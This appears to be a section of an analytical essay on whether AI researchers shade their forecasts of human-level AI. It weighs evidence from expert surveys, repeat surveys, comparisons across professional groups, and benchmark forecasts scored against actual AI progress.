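Even a complete set of honest stories would not show how many years researchers add to or subtract from their forecasts. One researcher may remember a humiliating remark for a decade and still answer every survey truthfully, while another may habitually add ten years to each forecast without noticing. In 2019, Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. An anonymous survey of this kind that asked about early and late dates in the same words would at least reach people who have no story they want to tell.

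## Comparisons across groups, over time and with outcomes

Even if researchers never talk about it, shading should leave traces in data that people collected for other reasons.

### Employees, academics and forecasters

If workplace norms shape survey answers, a university researcher with sceptical colleagues should give a later date than an equally well-informed researcher at an AI company.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The team included staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, rather than when AGI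 or HLMI would arrive. "Rapid" meant that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The table shows the range covered by the middle half of each group's answers. Karger and colleagues combined the company employees and policy researchers into one group, "AI experts".

| Group | Chance of slow progress | Chance of moderate progress | Chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
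| AI experts | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| General public | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost identical ranges, although they work in very different settings. Forecasts varied far more within each group than between the groups. This is some evidence that professional norms don't strongly influence forecasts for 2030.

It says less about company employees in particular, because the policy researchers make up nearly half of the AI experts. Even a separate comparison of the 27 employees with the 69 economists would be imprecise. If the middle half of a group's answers spans 43 points, the standard deviation is roughly 32 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

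$$\sqrt{\frac{32^2}{27}+\frac{32^2}{69}}\approx 7 \text{ points}.$$

A real difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. The survey also took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, even though they were offered $100 an hour. As in LEAP, respondents had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so their answers partly reflect their beliefs about what other people think.

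A survey by Anthropic found a much larger gap. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and both groups gave similar assessments of what AI can already do.

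Workplace norms might explain part of this gap, especially because the employer ran the survey. But the two groups also differ in their knowledge and the work they do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. A programmer who already works four times as fast with AI has reason to expect more from it than a nurse does, regardless of workplace norms.

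Even a comparison between AI researchers at companies and universities would be hard to interpret, because people's timelines may affect where they choose to work. Suppose 1,000 students finish doctorates in AI, and 200 of them expect AGI by 2035. If 30% of those 200 join AI laboratories, but only 5% of the other 800 do, the laboratories hire 60 people who expect AGI by 2035 and 40 who don't. Of the 900 graduates who work elsewhere, 140 expect it by then. The share is therefore 60% in the laboratories and about 16% elsewhere, even though nobody has changed their mind or misreported a belief.

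People who have left the laboratories could help to separate these explanations, since they made the same choice of career but no longer have the same employer. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current and four former researchers from leading laboratories. Most of the current researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the former ones had mixed views. Employers' influence on what people say could explain this difference, but it could also arise because doubters are more likely to leave or because former employees miss the latest results. One interviewee said that people inside laboratories are confident because they have watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Four former researchers are too few to settle the matter.

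ESPAI is less helpful on this point. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML, but university and company researchers publish at all of these venues, so this comparison doesn't separate the two groups. AI Impacts looked up where a sample of respondents worked, so it may be able to compare their predicted dates by employer.

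In ESPAI's 2023 survey, people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, so did about 18% of respondents and about 28% of everyone invited. If industry researchers gave dates ten years earlier than academics, correcting their share would make the average date only about one year earlier. Workplace norms could therefore distort ESPAI's headline date much more by changing what academics write than by changing how many company employees reply.

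A better test would follow people who change jobs. If their forecasts changed in their first week at a laboratory, before they had seen much unpublished work, their new colleagues would be a more likely cause than new evidence.

### The shift between 2022 and 2023

If researchers had been shading their answers, hiding early dates for fear of ridicule, those answers should have moved earlier once such dates became respectable, even without new evidence about AI.

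ESPAI's forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Grace and colleagues list events from that period, including the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed letters about AI safety and governments' first moves to regulate AI. ChatGPT gave researchers a reason to expect faster progress, and the letters made it less embarrassing to say so.

The changes seem at first to suggest that embarrassment played a part. The predicted date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 narrower tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years changed by only one year on average. Predicting that AI will soon fold laundry invites much less ridicule than predicting the end of human labour, so researchers would have had less reason to hold back on the narrower tasks.

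But a distant date can move earlier by more years than a near one. The comparison looks quite different if we measure the percentage by which the expected wait shortened, counting from the year of each survey.

| Forecast | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 7 years | 4 years | 43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 38 years | 24 years | 37% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |
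| A task whose date moved from 2031 to 2030 (illustration) | 9 years | 7 years | 22% |

The expected waits for HLMI and FAOL shrank by about the same proportion, which differs modestly from the proportion for a typical task. If respondents had come to feel that AI in general was progressing 50% faster than they had thought, that would explain most of this pattern without any change in candour.

Another set of answers suggests that researchers did not suddenly start revealing hidden opinions. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research done by AI makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. This idea could expose academics to derision, according to one of Field and colleagues' interviewees. If researchers had become much more willing to express embarrassing views, support for it should have risen. Yet in both years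 the median respondent thought there was an "even chance" that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI also stayed at 10%.

This evidence isn't decisive. The "even chance" option covered 41% to 60%, so it could hide a small change, and respondents could endorse the argument without expecting HLMI soon. Another result points the other way. The share of respondents who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their careers rose only from 56% to 60%. If ChatGPT had convinced researchers that progress was speeding up, the rise might have been larger, although most had worked long enough that one eventful year would hardly change their answer.

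The shading formula makes it easier to see why the headline dates can't separate the two causes. If a researcher's private estimate changes by $\Delta p$ and the respectable answer by $\Delta c$, her survey answer changes by

$$\Delta r=\frac{\Delta p+k\,\Delta c}{1+k}.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, her answer will move 13 years earlier if her private estimate moves 19.5 years earlier and the respectable answer stays the same. It will also move 13 years earlier if both move by 13, or if her private estimate stays the same and the respectable answer moves by 39. A 39-year move seems unlikely in sixteen months, but if $k$ were 2, the respectable answer would only need to move by 19.5 years. The surveys measured only $\Delta r$, so they can't distinguish between these cases.

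To tell the causes apart, we would need researchers who had experienced only one of them, but by October 2023 practically everyone in the field had heard of both ChatGPT and the letters. The causes were also connected. ChatGPT made the warnings seem more plausible, and a warning from Hinton is evidence about AI as well as something that makes it more acceptable to worry about it. A survey in early 2023, after ChatGPT but before the letters, would have helped, though some researchers would already have seen which way opinion was moving.

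### The same people asked twice

Two surveys are also hard to compare because different people answer each one. Asking the same people again removes this problem and should show whether individual researchers change their predicted dates.

For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had taken ESPAI in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable answers from both years. The group's combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 survey. Both surveys used the same definition of HLMI, so a change in wording can't explain the 14-year delay. But the change wasn't statistically significant, and with only 49 people it could easily be chance.

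Over the same period, researchers came to expect some narrower achievements sooner. The 2019 survey's new respondents thought AI would probably write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas those in 2016 had said 2059. A single shift in which forecasts were respectable does not easily explain both changes. The simplest explanation is that researchers revised their forecasts for tasks where they had seen progress, such as writing, and had no stable estimate for HLMI.

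LEAP has a larger group of repeat participants. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040 rather than the date of AGI. Panelists gave probabilities for levels on Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8.

On average, the experts' expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, about half as much as the superforecasters', which rose from 7.50 to 7.89. One might expect the experts to have moved more if they had been holding back bold views that were becoming acceptable, because superforecasters have less of a reputation among AI researchers to protect. It is more likely that the experts already knew more about AI in 2025, so the next nine months surprised them less.

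Although the average changes were small, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. A full level is a big step on this scale, since it separates electricity from agriculture. Some of these people must have had strong reasons to reconsider, but the movement in both directions also suggests that many participants are not firmly committed to their long-range forecasts.

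Repeat surveys can't detect a researcher who shades their private estimate the same way each time, such as by always adding ten years, because their answers will look consistent. They are more useful for finding people with no settled view, provided little happens in AI between the surveys, and nine months is too long a gap for that.

### Forecasts that came due

If experts give more cautious forecasts than they believe, AI advances should tend to come sooner than they predict. Forecasts of HLMI can't be checked yet, because nobody knows when it will arrive, but researchers have also made forecasts about tests and milestones whose outcomes are already known.

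In October 2026, Todd scored several groups' forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly expected it slightly too early.

Forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, were among the clearest misses. As a LEAP panelist, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

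LEAP panelists also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long human experts need. In the spring of 2026, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

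A third miss concerned difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The jump is therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but AI still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

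These results fit the idea that experts give more cautious forecasts than they privately believe. But they aren't independent evidence for it, because the same improvements in AI raised the scores on all three tests. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have guessed too low on all three.

#### The Millennium problem

The largest error appears to be in mathematics. In December 2024, researchers taking the ESPAI survey estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, and writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

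Early forecasts attracted ridicule. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A researcher who remembered exchanges like that might well have hesitated to give an early year.

But Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had publicly argued that AGI might arrive by 2030 and put up with accusations of falling for hype, so he had little reason to hide it if he thought AI would solve one soon. He explains that he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Many ESPAI respondents probably made the same honest mistake.

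Experts' forecasts varied widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at around 81% or more, while another quarter put it at around 30% or less. If that difference came mainly from experts shading their answers to sound respectable, the two groups would need to have very different ideas of what was respectable. It seems more likely that they disagreed about what AI could do.

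#### A group that was about right

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions for 2025 by 421 people whom the AI Digest had recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Their timelines were short, with half of them expecting HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
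|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at an annual rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

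They were almost exactly right about two of the tests, too high on one and too low on two. People could therefore forecast near-term progress fairly well, so the difficulty of the task alone doesn't explain why some experts' forecasts were far too slow. One explanation is that people in this group felt free to say what they believed, because early dates were normal among them. Another is that readers of an AI newsletter, most of whom expected rapid progress, sincerely made faster forecasts in a year when progress was rapid.

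The revenue forecast is harder to explain by shading. These people had no obvious wish to sound cautious, yet they expected only about half the revenue the companies earned. People can badly underestimate AI even when those around them welcome bold forecasts.

Good short-term forecasts also don't show whose HLMI date is right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as naive to conclude that AI is on track for the group's median HLMI date of 2030 because the group was about right on the tests. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI after 2030 had forecast 2025 just as well as those who expected it sooner, and perhaps slightly better. A person can agree that AI will master a programming test next year and still think it will be decades before AI can run a hospital or a building site.

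### Why slow forecasts need not be shaded

According to Todd, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than AI experts did. Superforecasters' reputations depend on accuracy, and they have no colleagues in machine learning who might call them alarmist. If they made a larger error without the experts' reason to shade their forecasts, honest underestimation could explain all of the experts' error.

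Experts could have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters and still have shaded their answers by giving later dates than they privately expected. Experts know more about AI, so their honest forecasts should have been more accurate by some unknown amount. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2026, when superforecasters had said 2036 and experts had said 2032. The experts might have privately expected 2032, or they might have privately expected 2029 and added three years. In both cases they would have beaten the superforecasters by four years. The comparison shows only that shading isn't needed to explain slow forecasts.

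Todd's account of his own errors suggests how honest forecasts can be wrong. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that this would last. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress starting from 10% may raise it to 20% rather than 12%. Anyone who thinks in percentage points will underestimate progress in the middle of the scale, even if they report their beliefs candidly.

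A professor might fear for her reputation if she predicted the end of human work by 2035, but she would probably not risk a grant by predicting a score of 40% on a programming test instead of 14%. If fear of sounding alarmist were the main reason researchers forecast slow progress, their errors should have been small on technical questions like this one, but they were large there too.

Superforecasters have also changed their forecasts more quickly than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the median expert's date. Six months earlier, when the groups disagreed, the experts had usually expected more progress. Superforecasters may simply correct their mistakes faster. But the same pattern would appear if experts had begun to lag behind the evidence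 because giving an early date could still hurt them, so it would be worth checking which group proves right.

Company leaders made the opposite error, though a smaller one. Todd suggests that someone would have done well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems harsher. By September it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including one each by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The two assessments are compatible, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, even though that error is small for someone planning a decade ahead. The ledger also deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely than most to be too early.

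The leaders' record is equally consistent with exaggerating for investors and with having better information, since their forecasts were closer than the experts' and they could see unreleased models. Forecasters can also be too early without a commercial motive. A nonprofit published the scenario *AI 2027*, and events have so far moved at 70–90% of the speed it described. At 80%, a development it placed 12 months away would take 15 months.

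Suppose one leader tells investors to expect a breakthrough in six months and believes it, while another tells them the same but privately expects it to take twelve. If the breakthrough arrives after a year, the two leaders will have identical forecasting records.
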